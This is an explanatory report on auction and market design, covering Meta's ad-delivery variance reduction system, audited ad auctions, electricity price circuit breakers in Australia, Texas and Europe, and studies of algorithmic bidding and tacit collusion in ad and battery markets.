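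Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend its Variance Reduction System (VRS) beyond housing, and it did so for employment and credit ads, with no legal targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product as a housing ad, 43–44% of its views went to Black users. The share was 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad, close to the 60–65% it got with no label. The comparison covers only three repetitions of one ad, but it suggests that the numerical targets for housing ads caused the difference. PYMNTS notes that the settlement did not cover education, health care or insurance.

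### After the settlement ended

Court oversight ran until 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether VRS would continue afterwards. The department's case summary, dated January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the last updated in December 2024. ConductAtlas's (2026) comparison of two versions of a Meta help page from September 2026 shows that Meta still had a special category for housing ads. The limits on targeting therefore probably survive, but the category alone doesn't show that VRS still adjusts bids.

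The paired-ad test would settle the matter for $40 a pair. It requires an ordinary advertising account and public voter records, but no court order. Some campaigners want a main remedy other than correcting bids. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends that platforms ask users which job, housing and credit ads they want to see, and use the answers instead of their own predictions of relevance.

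### Charging advertisers for harm

Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Auctions*, propose building audits into the auction. Suppose a seller of useless pills values an ad slot at $4 and its ad does $3 of harm to readers. A bookshop values the slot at $3 and harms nobody. The pill seller wins an ordinary second-price auction, and society gains $1 instead of $3. If the platform audits winners and charges each for the harm it caused, the pill seller will bid only $1, and the bookshop wins. Auditing one winner in ten and charging ten times the harm has the same average effect. The paper proves that this rule always picks the best set of ads, provided the penalties equal the harm exactly.

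The paper also covers penalties on everyone who enters, whether or not they win. These affect only the decision to enter, and those who enter still bid honestly.

Inaccurate audits can drive out useful advertisers while harmful ones stay. In the paper's example, a useful advertiser values a slot at $1 and a harmful one values it at $2. The platform audits one winner in ten, and the auditors penalise half of the harmful advertisers they check and, by mistake, 40% of the useful ones. The useful advertiser leaves when the penalty reaches $25, but the harmful one leaves only when it exceeds $40, so a penalty of $30 would remove only the useful advertiser.

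The estimated gains come from simulated auctions with 11,853 posts from X. Engagement stood in for what a post was worth to its author, and users' fact-checking notes stood in for harm. At the baseline estimate of harm, penalties on winners added $52 of social value per winning ad each month, and penalties on all entrants added $20. For the roughly 89,000 political ads that ran on Facebook each month in 2018, that would be about $4.6 million and $1.8 million a month. The paper calls these figures illustrative, and they are probably too high, because the simulation assumes that penalties on winners match the harm perfectly and that audits cost nothing.

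Penalties like these suit harm that the advertiser controls, such as a false claim about a pill. They would have done little about the skew in who saw the housing ads, because it came from Meta's own predictions and a fined landlord could not have changed it.

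## 2021 to 2026: circuit breakers in power emergencies

A circuit breaker responds only to the price, so unlike audits and penalties, it doesn't depend on finding out who caused a harm. Power markets keep breakers for rare emergencies. Two breakers, one in Texas and one in Australia, failed within sixteen months of each other.

### A running total with a trigger

Australia's breaker works separately in each region. AEMO's *Guide to Administered Pricing* (2025) describes a procedure that runs every five minutes:

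1. Add up the region's last 2,016 five-minute prices, which cover seven days.
2. Compare the sum with the cumulative price threshold, which the AEMC has set at A$2,225,900 until June 2027.
3. If the sum is higher, keep prices between −A$600 and A$600 per MWh from the next interval.
4. At 4 am, lift these limits if the sum has fallen back to the threshold or below.

The auction still chooses plants the same way, and only the published price changes. The sum uses the prices the auction would have produced without the limits, because the breaker would otherwise quickly reset itself.

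Reaching the threshold takes 96 intervals, or eight hours, at the A$23,200 cap if every other price that week is zero. If the price is A$80 for the rest of the week, seven and a half hours at the cap are enough. The hours don't have to be consecutive.

In the example region, an A$600 limit cuts Company A's maximum profit in a shortage from A$1,158,000 an hour to A$64,750, and the diesel plant can still cover its costs. In 2022 the imposed cap was only A$300.

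### Australia, June 2022

From mid-May 2022, gas in eastern Australia traded at A$30 to A$50 per gigajoule. A power plant that burns ten gigajoules per MWh spends A$400 per MWh on fuel when gas costs A$40, so it would have lost money under the imposed cap. Coal deliveries also fell short, the weather was cold, and 2.8 GW of large plants broke down between 9 and 13 June. AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022) describes what happened next.

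| Date | Event | Capacity AEMO ordered owners to make available (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Queensland's sum nears the threshold and owners offer less | 260 |
| 12 June | Queensland's breaker trips at 6.50 pm | 260 |
| 13 June | Breakers trip in New South Wales, South Australia and Victoria | 3,544 |
| 14 June | Shortages continue | 4,868 |
| 15 June | AEMO suspends the market at about 2 pm | 4,945 |
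| 23 June | Normal pricing returns, a day before the suspension formally ends | Last orders cancelled |

A flaw in how the sum was calculated helped the emergency spread. When a region exports power to a capped region, the rules limit the exporting region's price too, but that region's sum still counted the higher price that the auction had calculated. As owners in Queensland offered less power, calculated prices rose elsewhere, and three more breakers tripped within about 27 hours, partly because the sums included prices that no seller received.

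The cap also reduced the help AEMO got from buyers, because they had less reason to cut demand. On 10 June, factories and other price-sensitive users in New South Wales and Victoria had cut their evening demand by about 630 MW.

At times AEMO forecast shortfalls of up to a third of peak winter demand. It ordered individual plants to run, and each order added restrictions to the software that schedules the market. AEMO suspended the market because the automated systems could no longer handle these restrictions. During the suspension it paid prices from a schedule, which was based on prices from four weeks earlier and capped at A$300, according to AEMO's *Market suspension FAQs June 2022* (2022). No customer lost power involuntarily.

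AEMO blamed fuel prices, breakdowns, high demand, low wind and solar output, and the price caps on gas and electricity. The Australian Energy Council's *AEMO Market Suspension Report* (2022) argued that the caps had "greatly inflamed" the shortage. The council represents generators, which gain from higher caps, but AEMO's figures support this claim. Between 10 and 14 June, breakdowns and repairs removed a net total of about 1.2 GW, while the capacity that AEMO had to order into service rose by 4.6 GW. Owners short of coal or diesel also had reason to save it, so the cap may not account for all of the difference.

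### Repairing the breaker

The imposed cap doubled to A$600 in December 2022, enough to cover the fuel cost of the gas plant above until gas reaches A$60. AEMC (2023) kept it there until June 2028, and the AEMC Reliability Panel's *2026 RSSR Draft Report* (2025) proposed no change after that. The breaker is becoming slower to trip. In 2022 it tripped after seven and a half hours of prices at the market price cap, and under the levels recommended in the Panel's final report it would take eight and a half.

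The suspension exposed another flaw in the breaker, which would have let prices rise freely again when normal pricing returned on 23 June, even if the shortage had continued. The seven days before that date consisted entirely of suspension prices, none above A$300, so their sum could not exceed A$604,800, less than half the threshold at the time.

The generators Snowy Hydro and Delta Electricity asked for changes to the sum. Under the AEMC's *Calculating the cumulative price* (2026), the sum will leave out suspension prices, use earlier prices instead, and count the prices that exporting regions receive. AEMO objected to leaving out suspension prices because companies pay them, which adds to the financial strain that the breaker is supposed to measure. The AEMC saw merit in the argument but gave more weight to protecting retailers from insolvency after a suspension. The change takes effect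 in November 2028, more than six years after the crisis.

### Bidding as the threshold nears

A seller whose costs exceed the cap has reason to withdraw before the circuit breaker imposes it. AEMO saw "noticeable changes in generator bidding" on 10 June 2022, two days before Queensland's cap took effect. Forecasts had not predicted the resulting shortage. The timing suggests sellers were anticipating the cap, although some may have been short of fuel.

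A seller with low costs and market power, by contrast, has an incentive to avoid tripping the breaker. Company A would make about A$9.3 million from eight hours at the cap, but far less per hour once the breaker tripped. It would do better to stop pushing prices up just short of the threshold and start again as old prices dropped out of the sum. For this seller, the breaker works as a weekly limit on very high prices. Anyone can calculate the sum from published prices, so bidding software could easily stay within the limit.

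In the best recent test, the threat of a price cap did not deter bidders. The AER found that coal plants' commercial rebidding drove up prices in New South Wales and tripped the breaker in May 2024. The cap lasted from 8 to 15 May, but rebidding continued to cause high prices until early August. Companies may not have held back because several of them contribute to the running sum of prices that trips a region's breaker, so each gains from a price spike but bears only part of the cost of tripping it. The cap gave these plants no reason to withdraw from the market because it was far above the cost of coal, which averaged about A$64 per MWh even in 2025.

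### Texas switches its breaker off

Texas also pays plants mainly for the energy they produce, and in February 2021 its price cap was US$9,000 per MWh. A second limit protected buyers from a long run of high prices. Each year ERCOT, the grid operator, added up what a gas plant that ran only at peak times would have earned above its fuel costs. When the total passed three times the yearly cost of a new plant, a lower cap applied for the rest of the year. If a new plant cost $105,000 a year per MW, about 35 hours at $9,000 would trigger the lower cap.

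Winter Storm Uri froze almost half of Texas's generating equipment. Early on 15 February, ERCOT began cutting off customers, and the grid came within five minutes of total collapse. The price nevertheless fell as low as $1,200 per megawatt-hour, for reasons the Supreme Court of Texas explained in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024). ERCOT was holding some power in reserve to keep the grid stable, and it believed that its pricing formula counted those reserves as if the blackouts had ended. That evening the state's Public Utility Commission ordered ERCOT to count the blackouts as scarcity, and ERCOT manually entered a value that raised the price to $9,000.

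The same order suspended the lower cap, the only rule that limited how long buyers could face the highest price. The lower cap was the greater of $2,000 and 50 times the price of gas, so with gas above $180 per million Btu, it would have been higher than $9,000. The commission could instead have dropped the link to gas and reimbursed plants whose fuel cost more than $2,000, as Texas does now.

ERCOT ended the blackouts just before midnight on 17 February but held the price at $9,000 per MWh for another 33 hours. Potomac Economics (2021), the state's independent market monitor, argued that the order had required the price to drop when the blackouts stopped. It estimated that ERCOT had overpriced energy by $16 billion, but that correcting this and a related error would change payments by only $5.1 billion. The figures differ because many companies owned plants or had fixed-price contracts.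 For example, a price of $9,000 instead of $1,000 would overprice a utility's 1,000 MWh by $8 million, but the utility would lose only $800,000 if its own plants and fixed-price contracts supplied 900 MWh.

Of the $5.1 billion, $3.2 billion was for energy. Another $1 billion went to plants for energy they had not produced, and $0.9 billion came from pricing reserves above $9,000. The monitor considered these two smaller charges more harmful because even a company that had bought all its power in advance could not protect itself from them.

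Watson (2021) reports that Arthur D'Andrea, who chaired the commission, denied there had been an error. Large factories were still cutting their electricity use and reselling the power, and he feared that a lower price would bring them back too soon and cause new blackouts. ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, called the decision "a judgment call". The high price may have kept factories offline, but it was an expensive way to do that. The monitor found that ERCOT already had a surplus of running plants with bids far below $9,000.

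The regulators did not reprice the energy. Some utilities went bankrupt, and all three commissioners resigned. A lower court ruled that the commission had no power to set prices in this way, but the Supreme Court of Texas upheld the orders in June 2024.

Texas cut its cap to $5,000 in January 2022 and fixed the lower cap at $2,000. In November 2023, the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting Amendments to 16 TAC §25.509* added a faster circuit breaker. If prices are at the cap for 12 hours within any 24, the cap drops to $2,000 for a day or until a day after the emergency ends, whichever is later. Plants can claim back fuel costs above the limit, so they have less reason to withdraw than Australian generators had in 2022. However, the rule counts only hours at the cap, so 12 hours at $4,999 would not trigger it, whereas Australia's running sum of prices would count them almost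 in full. Texas' yearly tally would eventually trigger the lower cap if such prices continued.

ERCOT has limited sellers' bids in its real-time market to $2,000 since it opened a redesigned version of that market in December 2025, according to Yes Energy's *ERCOT RTC+B Market Redesign FAQ Part II* (2025). The day-ahead limit is still $5,000. Congested power lines can push prices in some places above these bid limits.

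### Europe's limit rises after a spike

The European Union's rule for day-ahead auctions works in the opposite direction. It raises the price limit when prices come close to it, on the theory that the limit should never stop buyers and sellers from agreeing on a price. Under the original rule, if the price in one country exceeded 60% of the limit for a single hour, the limit rose by €1,000 per MWh across the whole market about five weeks later. A price spike in France in April 2022 raised the limit from €3,000 to €4,000 per MWh. In August the price in the Baltic states reached €4,000, which should have raised the limit to €5,000.

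That increase never took effect, because governments and regulators were then trying to bring prices down. In January 2023 ACER, the agency of EU energy regulators, changed the rule so that the limit rises more slowly. Prices now have to pass 70% of the limit on at least two days within 30 before it rises, and each increase is €500.

The rule avoids the problem Australia had, where the price limit was below the cost of fuel. But a seller that can cause a price spike in one small country can also raise the limit for everyone. Under the old trigger, a spike of a single hour was enough. The new trigger makes this harder but does not remove the incentive.

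### Too fast for the breaker

On 21 June 2026 the price in South Australia hit the cap, then A$20,300, twice in one evening. *Decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time* (Heynes, 2026) compares the results of the region's 15 large batteries. The Mannum battery earned an estimated A$151,740, while Templers lost A$35,410 because it was one of two batteries buying power at the cap.

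Sahand Karimi, whose company OptiGrid sells battery software, puts the difference down to how much charge each battery held and how good its algorithm was. A battery that is nearly empty before an expected spike may bid to charge at almost any price, and the auction accepts that bid if the spike comes early. Karimi adds that a battery may be following an instruction from the operator, or still slowing down from the previous five minutes.

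A battery that buys at the price cap of A$20,300 and loses 15% of its energy in storage would have to sell at about A$23,900 to recover its cost, but the market did not allow prices that high. Bidding software could avoid this loss with a fixed limit of about A$17,300 on its buying bids, similar to the spending limits that advertisers set for their autobidders. The market's circuit breaker did not prevent the mistake, because two five-minute intervals at the cap add only A$40,600 to a sum of prices that had to pass A$1,823,600 to trigger it.

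Share markets built faster breakers after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push US share prices down by about 9% within the day, mostly within minutes. Prices began to recover after a five-second pause in trading of the main stock-index futures contract. Since 2013 each US share has had to trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 index stop the whole market for 15 minutes each, and a fall of 20% closes it for the day.

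Such halts can also speed up the fall they are meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading after a 5% drop and closed the market after 7%. It was triggered twice in four trading days, and regulators then dropped it. The second time, the market fell from 5% to 7% within about two minutes of reopening, as investors rushed to sell before it closed. Australian generators that withdrew before the price cap took effect were responding to the same kind of deadline.

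Stock exchanges can pause trading for five minutes because the shares still exist afterwards. Power stations have to match demand from second to second, so an operator can halt the price but not the deliveries. In 2022 AEMO had to replace the auction with orders to individual plants, about which it issued 483 notices. A circuit breaker for power therefore needs a way to cover costs above the imposed price cap, and an operator able to run the system manually.

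A flat cap also makes stored energy harder to manage. If the price is A$600 at both 3 pm and 7 pm, a battery gains nothing by waiting for the evening, when customers need it most. The operator then has to decide when it should run. After the suspension, AEMO said it still needed to find better tools for plants with limited energy.

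## 2020 to 2026: do bidding algorithms keep prices high?

Bidding software could keep prices a few dollars too high every evening through tacit collusion, without any agreement between the sellers, and a circuit breaker would not prevent this. In simulations, simple learning programs can collude in this way. Evidence from real auctions is scarce, and the most detailed study of electricity bidding points to a different danger, which arises when competing sellers buy their software from the same supplier.

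### How programs learn without communicating

Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle, which they buy for $20, and a program sets each shop's price once a day. At $30, they split ten sales a day and each make $50. If one shop cuts its price to $29, it takes all ten sales and makes $90 that day. But if the other then drops to $22 for five days and the first has to match it, each makes $10 a day. Over the six days, the shop that cut its price first makes $140, instead of the $300 it would have made if both had stayed at $30.

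Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that programs can discover this pattern by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score for every action in every situation, usually picks the highest-scoring action and sometimes tries another at random. The situation included the sellers' past prices, so a program could respond to a rival's price cut. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. After one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again.

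### Why the payment rule matters

Prices can stay away from the competitive level even if the programs remember nothing about their rivals. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an ad space worth $1 to each of them (the amounts are scaled to a dollar). They could bid any multiple of 5 cents from 5 to 95 cents. Each program kept one score per bid and, after every auction, updated only the score of the bid it had just made:

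new score = 95% × old score + 5% × (profit from this auction + 99% × highest score in the table)

In theory, both bidders should bid 95 cents in a single auction under either payment rule. In 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, the average price was 95 cents under the second-price rule and 24 cents under the first-price rule.

To see why, suppose both programs bid 20 cents in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and makes 40 cents per auction on average. Then one tries 25 cents, wins every time and makes 75 cents. The other keeps losing, tries different bids and eventually settles on 25 cents too. Now each makes only 37.5 cents on average. The first program hasn't bid 20 cents since the more profitable period, so its score for that bid still reflects the higher profits, and it tends to go back to it. The second soon follows, and the cycle starts again at a low price.

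In a second-price auction, a program that raises its bid to 25 cents when the next-highest bid is 20 still pays 20. It would also pay 20 if it bid 95, so it has no reason to lower its bid, and bids rise to the top of the range.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. When they started both programs on a low bid, the second-price auction still became competitive with enough experimentation. Limiting the programs to neighbouring bids made little difference. Adding a third bidder raised first-price revenue but did not remove the problem.

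First-price bids rose close to the competitive level when the auctioneer revealed the lowest bid that would have won. A program can use this figure to work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all its scores at once. If the rival is bidding 25 cents, for example, a bid of 20 would have earned nothing, so the program sharply lowers that bid's score. Google began giving buyers the same figure when it moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a formal proof that updating every score at once prevents collusion between programs of this type.

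These programs had no way to retaliate, so "collusion" describes their behavior only loosely. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that recent researchers distinguish prices above the competitive level from actual collusion. In an ad auction, the low price hurts the website selling the space, whereas a similar pattern in a power auction would raise the price.

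Real bidders also probably don't behave like this. According to *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the main bidding systems on large auction platforms spread a limited budget across auctions, as Ash's autobidder did with its multiplier, rather than learning a score for each bid. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning to set prices. It also cites simulations in which collusion disappeared when the programs experimented enough, and others in which it broke down when programs trained in one setting moved to a real market. The auction has nevertheless become a standard test, and *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reuses it with language models as the bidders.

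### Low ad prices without collusion

Some ad exchanges reported large revenue losses after switching to first-price auctions. Colluding software might explain the losses, but so might the bidders' goals. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* models bidders that maximise their return on investment, which is profit divided by cost, because advertisers often judge the firms that bid for them by that ratio.

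An advertiser that values a view at 80 cents and pays 40 cents makes 40 cents, a return of 100%. If it pays 20 cents, it makes 60 cents, a return of 300%. Halving the price raises the profit by half but triples the return, so a bidder judged by its return will accept a much lower chance of winning in exchange for a lower price.

The paper derives exact bids for a simple case. The table applies the paper's formulas to auctions in which each bidder is equally likely to value a view at any amount up to $1 and the reserve price is 5 cents.

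| Number of bidders | First-price bid for an 80-cent view, maximising profit | First-price bid, maximising return | Revenue compared with a second-price auction, when all maximise return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 cents | 21 cents | 45% lower |
| 5 | 64 cents | 60 cents | 6% lower |

In a second-price auction, both kinds of bidder do best by bidding their true value, so their goals make no difference. With only two bidders, a first-price auction loses nearly half its revenue, although each bidder is doing the best it can for itself.

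The researchers then let three common kinds of learning program compete for ten million rounds. The programs settled on the bids the theory predicts and did not push prices any lower. The researchers tested only a stable market with the same bidders throughout, and do not rule out collusion in real ad markets. But their result means that an exchange can't infer collusion from a fall in revenue alone, because it would have to know what the bidders were trying to achieve.

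### A simulated power market

Electricity sellers with market power can also raise prices without colluding. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to separate the effects of market power and collusion. They simulated four power plants of 35 to 42 MW on a seven-location network. A learning program ran each plant and chose how steeply its bids rose above its cost. The program had access to its own plant's output and profit and the price at every location, but not to rivals' bids.

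The researchers tested 18 settings that varied in demand, the differences between the plants' costs and whether the power lines had limits. The programs practised for 100,000 auctions in each. Without line limits, prices were only modestly above the competitive level. Any three plants could have met even the highest demand of 96 MW, so no single seller was pivotal. With line limits, prices rose much more, especially when demand was high and the plants had similar costs.

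From these settings, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou picked the three that looked most suspicious and applied three tests:

- They forced one plant to compete aggressively and watched whether the others cut their bids and later raised them again.
- They trained the programs again with almost no memory and little weight on future profit, to see whether the response disappeared.
- They let each plant in turn chase its best immediate profit. In a collusive market, the first plant to do so should gain briefly and then end up worse off than before.

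| Setting (all with line limits) | Rivals cut bids, then raised them | Response depended on memory and future profit | Chasing immediate profit backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Yes, two of three rivals | Yes | Yes |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No | No response to remove | No |

The results in the first two settings look like tacit collusion. Prices were also too high in the third, but the line limits seem to have given the plants enough market power to explain that.

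Even in the collusive settings, when the programs lost their memory, the retaliation stopped but bids stayed at roughly the same level and prices remained mostly high. Much of the excess price therefore came from the network, and a regulator who prevented collusion would have removed only part of it. The two positive results come from settings chosen because they looked suspicious, so they don't show how often collusion would arise.

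Seredyński and Tsaousoglou kept the bid cap at €4,000 per MWh, so their experiment provides no evidence on the effect of changing it. A lower cap might leave the programs less to gain from holding prices up, or it might give them a price to settle on, as legal ceilings did for American credit card companies.

### One software supplier, several owners

Outside the laboratory, researchers have found that competing German petrol stations earned higher margins after adopting pricing software, and that landlords in the United States who shared pricing software set rents as if they valued each other's profits. Eschenbaum (2026) cites both studies in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* and looks for a similar effect in Australian electricity, where AEMO publishes every bid.

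The bids don't show which software produced them, so Eschenbaum inferred it from software companies' investor documents, battery owners' public statements and known pairings of hardware and software. He linked 42 of the study's 52 batteries to 11 software suppliers. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 batteries and Fluence's Mosaic ran ten, and together they accounted for about two-thirds of the capacity whose software he could identify.

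| Region | Largest software supplier | Its share of battery capacity | Concentration score by software supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Fluence | 63% | 4,620 |
| Queensland | Tesla | 59% | 4,180 |
| Victoria | Tesla | 57% | 4,140 |
| South Australia | AGL (its own software) | 29% | 2,010 |

The score is the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The AER treats a power market as highly concentrated above 2,000, but it applies that threshold to all power plants, while Eschenbaum's scores cover only batteries.

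Batteries with software from the same supplier tended to change their bids at similar times, and this pattern became stronger after July 2025, when AEMO started publishing how much energy each region's batteries held. Within a region, the correlation between when two batteries changed their bids rose from 0.22 to 0.35 if they shared a supplier and stayed near 0.04 if they didn't.

That pattern alone doesn't show that anyone is holding prices up, because two owners with the same forecasting software will raise their bids at the same moment without coordinating. Shared forecasts can still cost buyers money. Suppose buyers use 1,200 MWh in a scarce hour and 800 MWh in an easy one, at prices of A$120 and A$80 per MWh. They pay A$208,000. If one shared forecast makes all the batteries respond more sharply, and prices become A$150 and A$50, the average price is still A$100, but buyers pay A$220,000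 because they use more when the price is high.

The new data also seem to have helped owners bid better for themselves. Eschenbaum found that a simple change to a battery's energy bids would have earned the owner more than A$10 in 17.4% of sampled cases before July 2025, and in 3.7% afterwards. The earlier period covered only April to June, so some of the improvement may be seasonal.

### What a battery should have bid

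To test whether a battery's bids served only its owner, Eschenbaum first had to estimate the value of its stored energy. Suppose the price at 6 pm is A$150 per MWh and a battery has enough energy to run for one hour. At 7 pm the price is equally likely to be A$300 or A$60, and any leftover energy will sell for A$70 overnight. By waiting, the battery would earn either A$300 or A$70, an average of A$185, so it should not sell at 6 pm. If it has enough energy for two hours, it should sell one hour's worth at 6 pm, because the second hour's worth would earn only A$70 later.

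Eschenbaum made this calculation for every battery, working backwards from 10 pm to the morning in small steps. The value depended on the time of day, how unusual the price was, how much demand remained after wind and solar, and how full the region's other batteries were. He updated the estimates each week using the previous 90 days of data. Batteries' energy levels were not public before July 2025, so he reconstructed them from records of charging and discharging. For the typical battery, the reconstruction had a correlation of 0.96 with the figures AEMO later published.

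Eschenbaum then changed the bids and reran the market using an open-source copy of AEMO's market program, which reproduces the published price to within 5 cents per MWh in the typical interval and to within A$20 in more than 97% of intervals. He looked at intervals between 4 pm and 10 pm in which a battery had capacity priced just above the clearing price. He moved 10%, 25% or 50% of that capacity down to the clearing price, left all other bids alone, and recalculated the price and every battery's profit. He made about 49,500 such changes, mostly to energy bids.

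### Whose profit the bids protect

Suppose the price is A$150 per MWh, and a battery is selling 60 MW and holding back 40 MW. Its stored energy is worth A$110 per MWh. If its owner offers another 10 MW for the next five minutes, the price falls by A$1.28, the median effect Eschenbaum found. The owner makes about A$32 on the extra energy and loses about A$6 on the 60 MW it was already selling. The net gain is about A$26, so an owner interested only in its own profit should offer the extra 10 MW.

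If other companies' batteries were selling 300 MW through the same software, the lower price would cost them A$32. If the software gave their loss the same weight as the owner's gain, the change would leave the group A$6 worse off, and holding back the 40 MW would make sense.

The conduct parameter, λ, is the weight that the bids appear to give to those other companies' profits. Bids are consistent with a given λ if no tested change passes this test:

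owner's gain + λ × change in profit of other owners' batteries with the same software > 0

A λ of 0 means each battery is bid for its owner alone, and a λ of 1 means the bids treat the other owners' profits as if they were the owner's. In the example, the left side is A$26 when λ is 0, A$10 when it is 0.5 and −A$6 when it is 1. Eschenbaum squared the positive amounts at each value of λ, added them up with weights to balance the sample, and chose the λ with the smallest total.

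For both Tesla and Fluence, the estimate was above 0.75, and mostly exactly 1, when the supplier ran about 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced close to the clearing price, which corresponds to roughly 20% to 60% of the batteries installed in a region. Below 30% there was no sign of the effect, although the sample was large enough to detect it. Above 70%, too few batteries belonged to different owners for the test to work.

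To estimate the annual cost, Eschenbaum took the bid change that would have been best for each owner, multiplied the resulting drop in price by the region's demand and scaled the total up to a year. The cost came to A$5.5 million, with A$3.1 million due to batteries on Tesla's software and A$2.4 million to those on Fluence's. Spread over the 189 million MWh generated in the market in 2025, that is about 3 cents per MWh. He considers the estimate conservative because it changes one battery's bids at a time, and prices would fall further if a whole group stopped holding back.

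### How strong the evidence is

Any battery that sells more lowers the price for all the others, so the same calculation might have made the batteries in any group appear to care about each other's profits. Eschenbaum therefore assembled 500 placebo groups of batteries with different software and different owners but the same number of units and the same capacity. Assuming that bidders cared about a placebo group's profits never explained the bids as well as assuming that they cared about the profits of batteries with the same software. He also measured the weight that owners gave to the profits of their own other batteries, which should be 1, and got about 1.

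Hindsight doesn't explain the result either, because the effect was concentrated in bids the software changed within 15 minutes of delivery, when the operator's price forecasts are accurate. The effect disappeared in bids submitted more than an hour ahead.

An owner may also have private reasons to hold back, such as battery wear or a contract. Eschenbaum calculated the hidden cost per MWh that would explain the bids equally well, and compared it with A$11, the largest change in his estimates of stored energy's value when he varied the method. For Tesla, the hidden cost would have to be A$16 in one of the four market-share ranges he tested and A$59 in another, and no finite cost was enough in the other two. The evidence for Fluence is weaker, because a cost of A$8 would be enough in one range and A$11 in another, both small enough to be measurement error.

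Even when λ was 1, the unexplained total fell by at most about 30%, so shared profits account for only a minority of the bids that looked too high. That explanation is also in doubt because batteries with the same software may share forecasting errors. If a supplier's forecast of 8 pm prices were too high, all its customers would hold back too much at 6 pm. The placebo groups would not reproduce this because their members use different forecasts.

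The 30% threshold is also puzzling, because software designed to maximise its customers' combined profit should do so at any market share, although the gain would be smaller at a low one. Eschenbaum had no access to the software, so he can't say whether a programmer built the effect in, a learning system found it or something else produces it. He also left out six days with long runs of very high prices, when holding back can be most profitable, and he couldn't tell whether any owner had changed supplier during the study.

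If the finding is right, the customers are losing money too. In the example, the owner gives up A$26 in five minutes to protect its competitors. It would benefit if they also held back, but it would do better if they held back and it didn't. A rival software company could win business by showing owners these missed profits.

### Why tests based on ownership miss this

Most market power tests group plants by owner. Suppose the example region needs 1,400 MW on a windless evening, and its conventional plants can supply 1,200 MW. Three companies each own a 100 MW battery. If one owner withholds its battery, the other suppliers can still provide 1,400 MW, so no single owner is pivotal. If all three withhold theirs, the region is 200 MW short. A program that bids for all three batteries is therefore pivotal, but a test of each owner would not detect this.

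PJM's test comes closer because it considers three sellers together, but it is based on the capacity they own, not the software they use. In the intervals where Eschenbaum found the effect, the batteries near the clearing price that used the suppliers' software belonged to 2.2 companies on average. In Queensland and Victoria, the concentration score for batteries was more than twice as high when calculated by software supplier as when calculated by owner.

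Electricity regulators have begun to write rules for bidding software. The AER now lists shared software as a risk, particularly if a supplier's system treats several companies' capacity as one block. But in the market share figures in its 2026 report, the AER assigns each plant's output to its owner. A test based on software would need information that only the owners and suppliers reliably have. Eschenbaum had to leave ten of his 52 batteries unassigned.

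### When buyers share an agency

Shared bidding has lowered prices in search advertising because the bidders are buyers. Advertisers often hire an agency to bid for them, and one agency may represent several competing firms. In the earlier running-shoe auction, Ash paid $2.50 a click for the top slot because Birch had bid $4.00, and Birch paid $2.40 for the lower slot because of Cedar's bid. If one agency worked for both Ash and Birch, it could cut Birch's bid to $2.41. Birch would still beat Cedar and pay $2.40, but Ash would pay $1.51. With 100 clicks on the top slot and 80 on the lower one, the search engine's revenue would fall by 22%.

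In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti (2021) measured how concentration among ad agencies affected prices in nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. Agencies were buying one another, so advertisers who had been bidding against each other through separate agencies ended up sharing one. Decarolis and Rovigatti used these mergers to separate the effect of concentration from other causes of price changes. They estimated that the average rise in concentration cut Google's revenue by about 11%.

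The 11% effect is far larger than Eschenbaum's 3 cents per MWh, but few people would want to reverse it on the same grounds, because advertisers gained from the lower prices at the expense of a company that a court later found to have charged more than competitive prices. An agency's power over a dominant platform can bring prices closer to the competitive level, though Google can recover some of its loss by raising reserve prices. The same agency could harm a small website that depended on advertising.

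### Have batteries made the market more competitive?

Declan Kelly of Flow Power argues in a WattClarity article that the focus on collusion misses the larger benefit of bidding software, which is that it helps small companies enter the power market. Running a trading team around the clock is expensive, and this once kept them out. The software removed much of that cost, so companies with no trading floor could build batteries and compete with established generators.

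The AER's figures support him. Its "shaping" category covers batteries and pumped hydro, which move energy from one part of the day to another. Capacity in this category rose from 4.4 GW in mid-2024 to 9.3 GW at the end of 2025, mostly because of new batteries, and the three largest owners' share fell everywhere on the mainland.

| Region | Three largest owners' share of shaping capacity, June 2024 | December 2025 |
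|---|---|---|
| Queensland | 84% | 56% |
| New South Wales | 85% | 74% |
| Victoria | 90% | 64% |
| South Australia | 96% | 68% |
| Whole market | 66% | 39% |

The wider market also benefited. The ten largest generators' share of the market's electricity output fell from 87% in 2021 to 77% in 2025. Average prices fell in every region in 2025, which the AER attributes mainly to new batteries, wind and solar. Batteries also began to compete harder with one another. In early 2024, they bid to charge only at prices below zero for 90% of the capacity they offered. Two years later, that share had fallen to 68% as batteries became more willing to pay for energy.

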